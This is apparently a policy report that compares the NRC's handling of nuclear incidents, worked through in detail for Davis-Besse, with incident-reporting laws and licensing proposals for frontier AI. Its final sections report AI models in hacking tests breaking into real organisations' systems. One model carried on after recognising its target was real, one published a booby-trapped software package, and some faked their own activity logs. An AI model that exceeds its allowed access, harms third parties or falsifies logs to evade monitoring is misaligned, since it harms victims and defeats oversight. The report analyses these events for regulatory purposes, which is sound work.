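The best argument for this discretion is that an event's category is a poor guide to how dangerous the plant is. Most scrams are harmless, and a safety function may be lost for ten minutes or ten months. Automatic suspension would also discourage candour much more than a fine does, and operators might hesitate to declare an emergency. A list of triggering events would not have covered Peach Bottom, where nothing had broken. The NRC could act there within a week because it did not have to wait for a particular kind of failure.

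But Peach Bottom is also evidence against relying on discretion. The NRC knew about four fines, a critical assessment and an operator with his eyes closed, but it let the plant run until someone tipped it off. Each problem looked manageable by itself. A fixed rule, such as one requiring a review of whether the plant should keep running once it had a certain number of serious violations, might have made the NRC investigate sooner and more thoroughly.

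Discretion can also produce outcomes that are hard to compare. When guards slept on duty at Peach Bottom two decades later, the NRC issued a white finding in February 2008, with no fine and no shutdown. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* mocks this response as trivial, but it also notes that the cases differ because managers in 1987 had knowingly tolerated the sleeping. Sleeping guards also pose a different danger from sleeping reactor operators. Both decisions may be right, but a licensee could not easily have predicted either from the regulations.

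Pressure on the people who decide is harder to guard against. A shutdown can cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars and deprive a region of much of its electricity. Executive Order 14300 now directs the NRC to weigh the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power in its licensing and related regulatory work, as the NRC notes in its hearing proposal. The order leaves the NRC's power to shut a dangerous plant in place, but it could make staff more reluctant to use that power in a doubtful case. If they decide not to act, the public may never learn that they considered it, unless someone forces them to explain by filing a petition.

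## Davis-Besse: a reactor case from missed warning to penalty

Davis-Besse is a pressurised water reactor at Oak Harbor, Ohio. In March 2002, workers found that acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the cooling water. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, called this the industry's most serious safety issue since Three Mile Island in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004). The licensee, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, reported the damage promptly after discovering it, but the corrosion had already gone on for years.

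### Warnings before 2001

The lid, or head, is a steel dome 6.63 inches thick. Sixty-nine tubes called nozzles pass through it for the equipment that moves the control rods. The cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. If the water leaks through a cracked nozzle, the acid can corrode the lid.

The NRC had known about this kind of corrosion since the 1980s, and in 1988 it told licensees to set up programmes to control it. In 1993 the industry concluded that a leak was unlikely to do severe damage because staff would notice it first. The NRC agreed, according to its *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014).

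According to the NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (2005), staff at Davis-Besse recorded in 1996 that the small openings in the structure around the reactor head let them inspect only 50 to 60% of its surface, so they could not be sure of noticing a problem. The company had planned since 1994 to improve the openings but put the work off. The notice also describes the refuelling in April 2000, when workers found heavy acid deposits on the head and removed only some of them. An engineer still signed a log stating that they had done the cleaning "without deviation". Staff closed three internal reports about the deposits without finding the source of the acid, and the reactor restarted on 18 May.

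More signs followed. Acid fouled the air coolers in the containment building so quickly that by December 2000 staff were cleaning them about every eight weeks. Acid and rust clogged the filters of radiation monitors, and the reactor was losing more water than anyone could explain. Staff entered all of this in the corrective action programme, but nobody connected the entries. According to Nuclear Engineering International, FirstEnergy later conceded that "no collective significance was recognised".

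### The 2001 bulletin and the unissued order

On 3 August 2001, after nozzles had cracked at another plant, the NRC issued Bulletin 2001-01, asking operators of pressurised water reactors about the condition of their nozzles and their past and planned inspections. The NRC was worried that cracks running around a nozzle could make it break off and leave a hole in the vessel. For Davis-Besse, the bulletin recommended a shutdown by 31 December.

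FirstEnergy replied on 4 September and 17 October. It mentioned no obstacles to inspecting the head and wrote that the 2000 inspection had found "no visible evidence of nozzle leakage". In fact, the deposits had been too thick for staff to inspect every nozzle. The company also wrote that it had inspected and cleaned the head in 1996, although its internal reports recorded both jobs as incomplete.

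FirstEnergy planned to inspect the nozzles in April 2002. It argued that waiting for the refuelling shutdown would reduce workers' radiation dose and add little risk. The NRC's *Daily Status Report* of 21 November 2001 records that staff had safety concerns about the plan. According to *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision*, a critical account that draws on NRC papers, they prepared an order to shut the reactor by 31 December. They never issued it, and instead agreed that the plant could run until 16 February 2002.

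The NRC later said that it would have shut down the plant immediately if it had known about the leak, so the false answers mattered. But they do not fully explain the delay, since the staff had been worried enough to draft an order without knowing about it. An order would also have been awkward to defend, because the licensee could have demanded a hearing and the best evidence was on top of the reactor, which had to shut down before anyone could inspect it properly.

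### What workers found

The reactor shut down on 16 February. At about 1:30 p.m. on 27 February, ultrasonic tests showed that a nozzle had cracked all the way through. FirstEnergy called the Operations Center at 3:42 p.m., well within the eight hours allowed for reporting a seriously degraded safety barrier. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for March 6, 2002* (2002) records an update on the evening of 5 March, when the company reported leaks in two nozzles and said it had completed its inspections.

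That same day, a machine repairing the third nozzle unexpectedly turned 15 degrees. The nozzle had tipped against its neighbour, which could not have happened if solid steel had surrounded it. Over the next few days, workers removed the nozzle and washed away the deposits. They found a cavity 5 to 7 inches long and 4 to 5 inches wide, according to the inspection team's report, NRC (2002).

The acid had eaten through all 6.63 inches of the structural steel. Only the stainless steel lining, 0.24 to 0.38 inches thick, had kept the water in at full operating pressure, and it had bulged 0.12 inches into the cavity. The designers had added the lining to resist corrosion and had not relied on it to hold pressure. The NRC's *News and Correspondence for 2002* also lists a crack that staff found in the lining in September.

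The inspection team estimated that the acid had exposed about 30 square inches of lining, but a later NRC analysis put the area at 16.5 square inches. The cavity was wider at the top than at the bottom, which may explain some of the difference.

### From the telephone call to restart

The day counts in the table start from 6 March 2002. According to the inspection team, that is when FirstEnergy first told the NRC that the head itself had corroded. An early NRC notice gives the date as 8 March, probably because the company supplied the information in stages.

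| Date | Step | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March 2002 | An augmented inspection team begins work | 6 |
| 13 March 2002 | A confirmatory action letter records six commitments, including not to restart without NRC approval | 7 |
| 29 April 2002 | FirstEnergy submits its LER | 54 |
| 30 April 2002 | The NRC announces a special oversight panel | 55 |
| 3 May 2002 | The inspection team reports | 58 |
| 2 October 2002 | A follow-up inspection lists ten apparent violations | 210 |
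| 29 May 2003 | The NRC makes its red finding final | 449 |
| 8 March 2004 | The NRC agrees to restart | 733 |
| 21 April 2005 | The NRC proposes a civil penalty of $5.45 million | 1,142 |
| 20 January 2006 | FirstEnergy settles the criminal case for $28 million | 1,416 |

The NRC secured the plant within a week and then took more than three years to propose a penalty. Part of the delay was deliberate, because the first team's job was only to establish the facts, and the NRC left looking for violations and estimating the risk to the follow-up inspection. A separate investigation into whether anyone had acted wilfully lasted until August 2003.

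The company filed the LER more than three weeks after the inspection team finished its work at the plant. The report was still on time because the 60-day limit, counted from the first call, fell on a Sunday and the company filed the next day.

The red finding, which FirstEnergy did not contest, had little practical effect because the reactor had been shut for 15 months and the oversight panel was already supervising it. In August 2002, the panel had sent the company a restart checklist. During the shutdown, FirstEnergy replaced the damaged head with an unused one and found serious faults in two other safety systems.

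The confirmatory action letter therefore kept the reactor shut for two years. The NRC did issue an order in February 2004 (the date given in the digest), but to set conditions for restarting. FirstEnergy had to pay for outside assessments of the plant every year for five years. According to the notice of violation, the NRC decided on 8 March 2004 that the plant could restart safely.

### How close it came

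According to the NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005), three faults together added about 6 chances in 1,000 of core damage in the year before the shutdown. The first was the damaged reactor head. The second was that loose debris and unsuitable paint in the containment building could have blocked the sump, a pit from which emergency pumps draw water after a leak. The third was that debris could have wrecked the high-pressure pumps.

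Most of the risk came from one sequence of failures. The analysts put the chance of a large break in the head during that year at 0.03, compared with a normal chance of 0.000005 for a large break anywhere in the cooling system. They put the chance of debris blocking the sump after such a break at 0.2, and the chance that the pumps could not cope with the blockage at 0.8:

0.03 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0048

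That accounts for almost 5 of the 6 chances in 1,000. The analysts' figures imply roughly a one in five chance of a leak accident of any size at the plant that year. Most such accidents would have been small breaks, which the emergency systems were much more likely to handle.

These numbers are uncertain because they depend partly on experts' judgement of how fast the cavity had grown. When the NRC varied its main assumptions, the estimate ranged from about 2 to 30 in 1,000 (NRC, 2004). Only four events since 1979 had ranked higher, including Three Mile Island and a 1985 loss of feedwater at Davis-Besse.

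The damaged head alone added more than 1 chance in 10,000 of core damage, enough for a red finding. The NRC graded the sump yellow and the pumps white. Grading each fault separately shows how serious each mistake was, but it understates their combined danger, because a leak in the head would have made the plant depend on the faulty sump and pumps.

Under the NRC's current ranges, a risk of 6 in 1,000 would call for an incident investigation team, which must also examine the agency's own conduct. In March 2002 nobody knew about the problems with the sump and the pumps, so sending a smaller team was easier to justify. The NRC set up a separate task force to examine its own part in the case.

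### The fine and the criminal case

The $5.45 million penalty covered five violations:

| Violation | Grade | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Running the reactor with a leak that its technical specifications prohibited | Red | $5,000,000 |
| False records of the 2000 cleaning and inspection | Level I | $110,000 |
| Closing reports about the deposits without finding or fixing the cause | Level II | $110,000 |
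| Not cleaning and inspecting the whole head | Level II | $110,000 |
| False answers to the 2001 bulletin | Level I | $120,000 |

The NRC seldom fines a licensee over a coloured finding, but it made an exception because the violation was so serious and the company had performed so badly. It could have charged far more. The leak lasted at least from 18 May 2000 to 16 February 2002, and the legal maximum rose from $110,000 to $120,000 a day during that time:

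169 × $110,000 + 471 × $120,000 = $75.1 million

The NRC charged a fifteenth of that. It said its aim was to deter violations, not to punish, and it took into account what the long shutdown had already cost the company. It limited each of the other four penalties to the maximum for a single day, so FirstEnergy paid $120,000 for the false answers that had helped keep its reactor running. The total was still the largest single fine the NRC had ever proposed, according to its *$5,450,000 Fine for Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Violations* (2005).

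The false answers had much more serious consequences in the criminal case. The NRC's investigators had concluded that the violations were wilful and referred the case to the Justice Department. In January 2006 FirstEnergy agreed to pay $28 million in return for deferred prosecution. The Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006) calls the whole sum a fine, but the NRC's digest describes it as a mix of penalties, restitution and community service projects. Together with the civil penalty, the total was $33.45 million. The company admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to persuade the NRC that the plant could safely run past 31 December 2001.

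Prosecutors also charged three people who had worked at the plant. Jurors acquitted one and convicted the other two, who each received three years' probation. Their fines were $7,500 and $4,500.

The NRC separately ordered four people banned from licensed work for five years. One of them, David Geisen, successfully challenged his ban even though a jury had convicted him. An NRC licensing board found that the agency's staff had not shown he knew the information he provided was false, and the Commission upheld the board's decision.

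### A duty that begins at discovery

FirstEnergy made its first telephone report 2 hours and 12 minutes after the test result. The company itself concluded that the nozzle had probably been leaking for six to eight years. During that time the reporting rules produced no warning about the head because nobody at the plant had identified the leak. Any reporting duty that begins at discovery has this basic weakness, since a company that inspects less will find less to report.

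FirstEnergy had arguably discovered enough in 2000 to require a report. The NRC later found that the company knew about deposits too extensive to blame on the harmless kinds of leak, and the present guidelines would not let a licensee wait for certainty before reporting. But none of the five penalised violations was a failure to make a telephone report or file an LER. The NRC punished the company for operating the reactor with the leak, neglecting the leak's causes and giving false information. These violations were easier to prove than when suspicion became discovery.

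The wider record of LERs was also incomplete. When the NRC's task force reviewed boric acid leaks at US plants since 1986, it had to add two cases of reactor head damage that no LER had recorded, according to an appendix to its report.

Reports from one plant can still help expose a hidden fault at another. The NRC sent its 2001 bulletin because of cracking at other plants, and this led to the inspection at Davis-Besse. Even then, FirstEnergy found the cavity "by chance" during the repairs, according to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, an Energy Department summary.

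The bulletin was also weak because it asked the company to describe a danger that the company had financial reasons to play down. The plant's internal fault reports contradicted the company's answers, and an inspector who compared them could have noticed. This is a good reason to keep inspecting corrective action programmes closely, and an argument against the 2026 cut in those inspections.

### What the investigators concluded

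The NRC's Lessons Learned Task Force reported in September 2002 that the damage could have been prevented. It found that the NRC, FirstEnergy and the wider industry had not followed up properly on experience at other plants. It also found that FirstEnergy had not given safety problems enough attention, and that the NRC had not used information it already had when it assessed the plant. Senior managers accepted 49 of the task force's 51 recommendations, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*.

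GAO reached a similar view in May 2004. It found that NRC inspectors knew of signs of leakage and corrosion but did not recognise their importance or fully pass the information on. According to CBS News, GAO also said an earlier shutdown would have revealed the hole and doubted that the NRC had dealt with all the causes. In a letter to GAO that month, the NRC had complained that the draft report did not give a balanced picture of its actions.

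The sharpest dispute was over the decision to let the plant run until February. ENR reported that the NRC's Inspector General, Hubert Bell, found in December 2002 that staff had allowed the delay largely out of concern about what a shutdown would cost FirstEnergy. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, the NRC's chairman, Meserve (2003), replied for a unanimous Commission. He accepted part of one of the five findings and called the others "unjustified, unfair, and misleading".

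The Commission was right that the delay was short compared with the years of corrosion. Shutting down on 31 December would not have prevented the hole. But the plant ran for another 47 days with it. If the added risk had been spread evenly over the year, those days would account for about 0.8 of the 6 chances in 1,000:

0.006 × 47 ÷ 365 = 0.0008

The true share was probably higher, because the damage was getting worse. The NRC may reasonably consider a licensee's costs when a plant is clearly safe enough to run. But its staff had been worried enough about Davis-Besse to draft a shutdown order, so FirstEnergy's costs should have counted for very little.

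A second inquiry by the Inspector General examined the April 2000 refuelling, when NRC inspectors could have followed up on the deposits. In *Response to Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry Case No. 03-02S*, Collins (2004) agreed on behalf of the NRC's staff that the agency needed to improve how it finds and responds to such problems, and noted that the task force had already identified similar issues.

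### What the NRC changed

Within two weeks of learning about the cavity, the NRC asked other operators of pressurised water reactors about the condition of their vessel heads. It later ordered plants at risk of similar damage to inspect the head's surface for deposits and to test the nozzles with methods that could find cracks before they leaked. Mandatory inspection is a better safeguard than a reporting duty alone because the licensee has to look even if it suspects nothing.

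The NRC also set up a group to collect and assess operating experience from US and foreign plants, and it began to review incoming event reports at a daily meeting. Every three years, it now checks a sample of licensees' promises to see whether they kept them. It gave inspectors new training on boric acid and on questioning what they see. The NRC considered weak safety culture a root cause of the damage, so it began to look for signs of it during inspections and assessments.

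In 2010 an inspection required by the NRC found flaws in 24 nozzles on Davis-Besse's replacement head. The cracking had begun unusually early, partly because the head had run slightly hotter than expected. This time there was only a little boric acid on the surface, and it had not weakened the steel. The NRC sent a special inspection team, which agreed that the head was fit to return to service, but the agency required the company to replace it again in 2011.

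## Incident-reporting duties of frontier AI developers

Companies that train the most capable AI models now have incident-reporting duties. The European Union's duty has applied since August 2025 and California's since January 2026, and New York's begins on 1 January 2027. Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). None of these laws requires a developer to hold a licence. The state laws mostly require a report only after serious harm, whereas most of the NRC's triggers concern failures of equipment or barriers that occur before anyone is hurt.

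### California's SB 53

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, "took effect this year", as the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) puts it. It applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The full text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

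1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine what the model does), and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

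A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

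The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police instead of Cal OES. Developers and members of the public can both report incidents through the confidential portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

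A report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. Cal OES must review developers' reports and may pass them to other parts of government. The reports are exempt from California's public records law because the legislature thought their details could endanger the public or hamper the response. From January 2027, Cal OES must give the legislature and the governor an annual summary of anonymised, combined information.

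Under SB 53, a large developer, defined as one with annual revenue above $500 million, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to report. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty, in court. Smaller companies that train frontier models must also report, but the law sets no fine if they don't.

Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must publish and follow a safety framework, or face the same maximum penalty. These duties give the state some information before anything goes wrong, although each company designs its own assessments.

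### New York's RAISE Act

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments bring the law close to California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the two laws define a critical safety incident in largely the same way. The law firm Davis Polk describes two tiers of developer, with heavier duties for large developers.

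New York's deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours. According to *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), the agreed version counts the hours from when the company determines that a critical safety incident occurred. That gives the company some control over the clock, which doesn't start while the company is still debating whether an event qualifies. The NRC avoids this for LERs by counting from when staff first see the problem.

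Reports will go to New York's Department of Financial Services, which can write rules under the law and could use them to specify when a determination is due. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that these fines are lower than in the original bill, and that the final law also omits third-party audits and whistleblower protection. California's SB 53 does protect employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger or a breach of the law.

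### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Act presumes that a model has such risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. High-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, have a separate reporting duty, and the European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on incident reporting covers only that duty.

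A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This is much broader than California's definition, because one badly injured person is enough and the harm need not be physical.

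The Act itself sets no number of days for these providers. The deadlines come from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can follow to show that they comply:

| What happened | First report due, after the provider learns that its model was involved |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
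| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The provider then updates an unresolved case at least every four weeks and files a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must cover the chain of events, the root cause, any safeguards that failed or were bypassed, and what the company has done in response. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* records that the Commission issued a form for these reports in November 2025.

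Signatories also promise to keep the records needed for such a report. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that by the time a company notices an incident, the early signs of it are often scattered and easily overwritten. A provider that hasn't signed the Code must still report without undue delay, but it can argue about how soon that is.

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market have until August 2027. The Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, when it gained powers to demand information, get access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can now fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million.

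### No federal law displaces the state laws

In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Overriding a state law takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling, so an executive order can't do it alone. The United States still has no comprehensive AI statute. In September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies met Trump and endorsed self-regulation instead, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

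SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a developer's federal contract. Cal OES may also let developers follow a federal reporting standard instead of the state's, if the federal standard is substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer that took this option and then broke the federal standard would also be breaking California law.

### The AI duties beside the NRC's

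| | NRC call and LER | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026 | Yes | Yes | No, starts 1 January 2027 | Yes |
| Who reports | Reactor licensees | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Largely as in California | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| What counts | Mostly failures and unsafe conditions, whether or not harm follows | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, and some deception by models | Largely as in California | Serious harm; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
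| Deadline | Call: 1, 4 or 8 hours. LER: 60 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| What starts the clock | Call: usually the event, or its discovery if later. LER: discovery | Discovery | The company's determination | Learning that the model was involved |
| Recipient | NRC | Cal OES | Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
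| Full account of causes | LER only | No | No | Yes, under the Code |
| What the public sees | Most calls and LERs | Annual summary at most | Annual summary at most | Nothing routinely |
| Maximum penalty | $372,240 per violation per day | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Routine inspection | Yes, with inspectors based on site | No | No | No, but the Commission can demand access to the model |
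| Licence at stake | Yes | No | No | No, but the Commission can order a recall |

### Failed safeguards and near misses

Suppose a developer discovers that a software fault switched off the filter that stops its model from helping to make biological weapons. The filter was off for 30 days, and nobody seems to have used the model for that purpose. California and New York would not require a report, because nobody was hurt and the model deceived no one. The EU would probably not require one either. A reactor licensee whose emergency generator had been broken for 30 days would have to file an LER, even if the plant never needed the generator.

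The state laws treat stolen weights similarly. A thief who copies a frontier model can remove its safeguards and use it indefinitely, but the theft is not reportable under the first of California's four headings until someone is injured. The drafters could have used a wider definition, since SB 53's separate chapter on whistleblowers has one that includes property damage. The EU Code does better by giving signatories five days to report a serious theft and requiring a full report to mention any related near misses the company has noticed.

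Only the fourth of California's headings, on deceptive models, requires no harm, and officials have already had to decide what it covers. In summer 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal hacking test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow of Cal OES told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons: the law covers only death, injury and catastrophic harm, and it excludes safety evaluations.

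The statute is less clear than that. Its exception for evaluations applies only to the fourth heading, and only to evaluations designed to bring out deception, whereas OpenAI was testing hacking. Later in August the research group METR reported that the models had faked parts of their own activity logs, which sounds much like deceiving the developer to defeat its monitoring. This would still have to show a "materially increased catastrophic risk", and SB 53 gives no way to measure that. Some of the NRC's triggers are just as vague, but licensees can consult its guidelines.

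### What the recipient can do with a report

The NRC can compare a licensee's account with what its own inspectors see. SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to enter a developer's offices, question its staff, test its models or order a fuller report. A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but doesn't have to. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so prosecutors could act against a dishonest report, but a short, vague report could easily be true.

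In September 2026 California passed laws to certify independent organisations that check AI models and to regulate AI auditors, but the state still doesn't require developers to hire either. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the final law dropped that requirement.

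The Commission's power to order a recall is the closest equivalent to suspending a reactor's licence. An order to a reactor licensee stops the reactor itself, but a recall only takes a model off the EU market, so the company could go on using it internally outside the EU.

### Filings and enforcement so far

No public count exists of incident reports under any of these laws. California's first annual summary is not due until January 2027, New York's reporting duty has not begun, and the Commission does not routinely publish the reports it receives. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with SB 53. No authority appears to have penalised a developer for failing to report an incident.

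Officials' information about the Hugging Face attack has come from OpenAI's own disclosures and from ordinary legal powers. A coalition of 15 states demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed the company, as Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

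Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. In the complaint, he blames the attack on the company's lack of safeguards (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026), and he called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The state would find it awkward to fine OpenAI for not reporting, because Cal OES had already said that the company had nothing to report.

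### Why the definitions are narrow

Both state legislatures first passed broader bills. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and the version of New York's RAISE Act passed in June 2025 would have required developers to report stolen model weights, critical failures of safety controls, and models acting without a user's request. An event counted only if it showed an increased risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone was hurt.

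Hochul objected that New York's bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". In California, eight members of Congress called the dangers that SB 1047 was meant to address "hypothetical", some technology leaders called them science fiction, and OpenAI opposed the bill. Newsom wrote in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public false confidence. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told KQED that he had worked to produce a bill the governor would sign. Cal OES now defends SB 53 on the grounds that it was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

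The NRC's experience partly supports Hochul and Cal OES, because its broad first rule brought in many trivial calls. But the NRC narrowed the rule after three years of taking those calls, so it knew which ones it didn't need. California started with a narrow rule, so it will have few minor reports to learn from.

This fits poorly with the law's purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, describes the law as a way to gather evidence about AI risks before legislators commit to stricter rules. It also concludes that California will need to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Reporting under a definition that left out the best-known incident of the law's first year won't produce much of that evidence.

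IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* argues that incidents this severe can go entirely unreported under the California, New York and Illinois laws, and that even a reportable one leads to little more than a summary. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. The bill's wording seems to support him, although a report within 72 hours would have informed the state without preventing anything.

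OpenAI has since changed its position, saying in August that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). On 18 November the state published recommendations that include wider incident reporting and compulsory outside testing (summarised in Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Developers would not have to report anything more unless the legislature passed these recommendations.

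## Which NRC features could work in a frontier AI licence

If companies needed a licence to train or release frontier models, the government could withdraw it after a serious incident. Several NRC features would suit such a licence, mainly those that concern the condition of a company's safeguards. Features that depend on calculating the chance of an accident would not work yet.

### Licensing proposals since 2023

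In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities, where other rules looked inadequate, and warned that licensing the models of the time might burden developers too much. They described a deployment licence, which would let a company release a model widely, and a development licence, which would let it build one. A development licence might be necessary because someone could steal or leak a model before its release. If the government withdrew only a deployment licence, the company could keep using the model internally.

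That year Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Senate that his company supported licensing. Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND also supported it. *Certified Safe* (2024) recounts that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a framework under which developers would need "adverse incident reporting programs" to hold a licence. The framework would also have let regulators audit applicants. A developer that stopped reporting would presumably have put its licence at risk, much as a reactor licensee does.

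The senators' later bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, contains no licence. It would require developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that refused could not deploy its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. But the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer could do badly in the tests and still deploy. Within 360 days the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including any licensing requirements.

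The bill defines an "adverse AI incident" but doesn't set up a routine duty to report one. Instead, the programme would test how likely each system is to cause one. The definition is also too broad, as the NRC's first reporting rule was. It includes any case where a system behaves contrary to its instructions, which would cover a chatbot that ignores a word limit.

Proposals from 2026 would let the government stop a dangerous model without licensing its developer first, so they resemble an NRC order more than a licence:

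- In July, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Representative Ted Lieu introduced a "kill switch" bill. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The government could also restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reported.
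- In September, senators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported.
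- The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

Hawley and Blumenthal also pressed for a vote on their own bill in September, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson replied to such calls by saying Congress should "not smother American innovation". Congress has passed none of these proposals.

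### Four break-ins during safety tests

Four incidents at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, are a good test of which NRC features could work in an AI licence. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It began the search on 23 July, stopped all such tests the same day, and by the next day had found three cases of Claude breaking into a real organisation's systems. It contacted the victims on 27 July but had still not reached one of them when it disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July.

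Each test was a mock hacking exercise in which the model had to find a hidden piece of information on another machine. The prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. The models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its released models, because the tests were meant to measure what they could do.

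- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real and carried on, reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a booby-trapped package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.
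- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the target was real.

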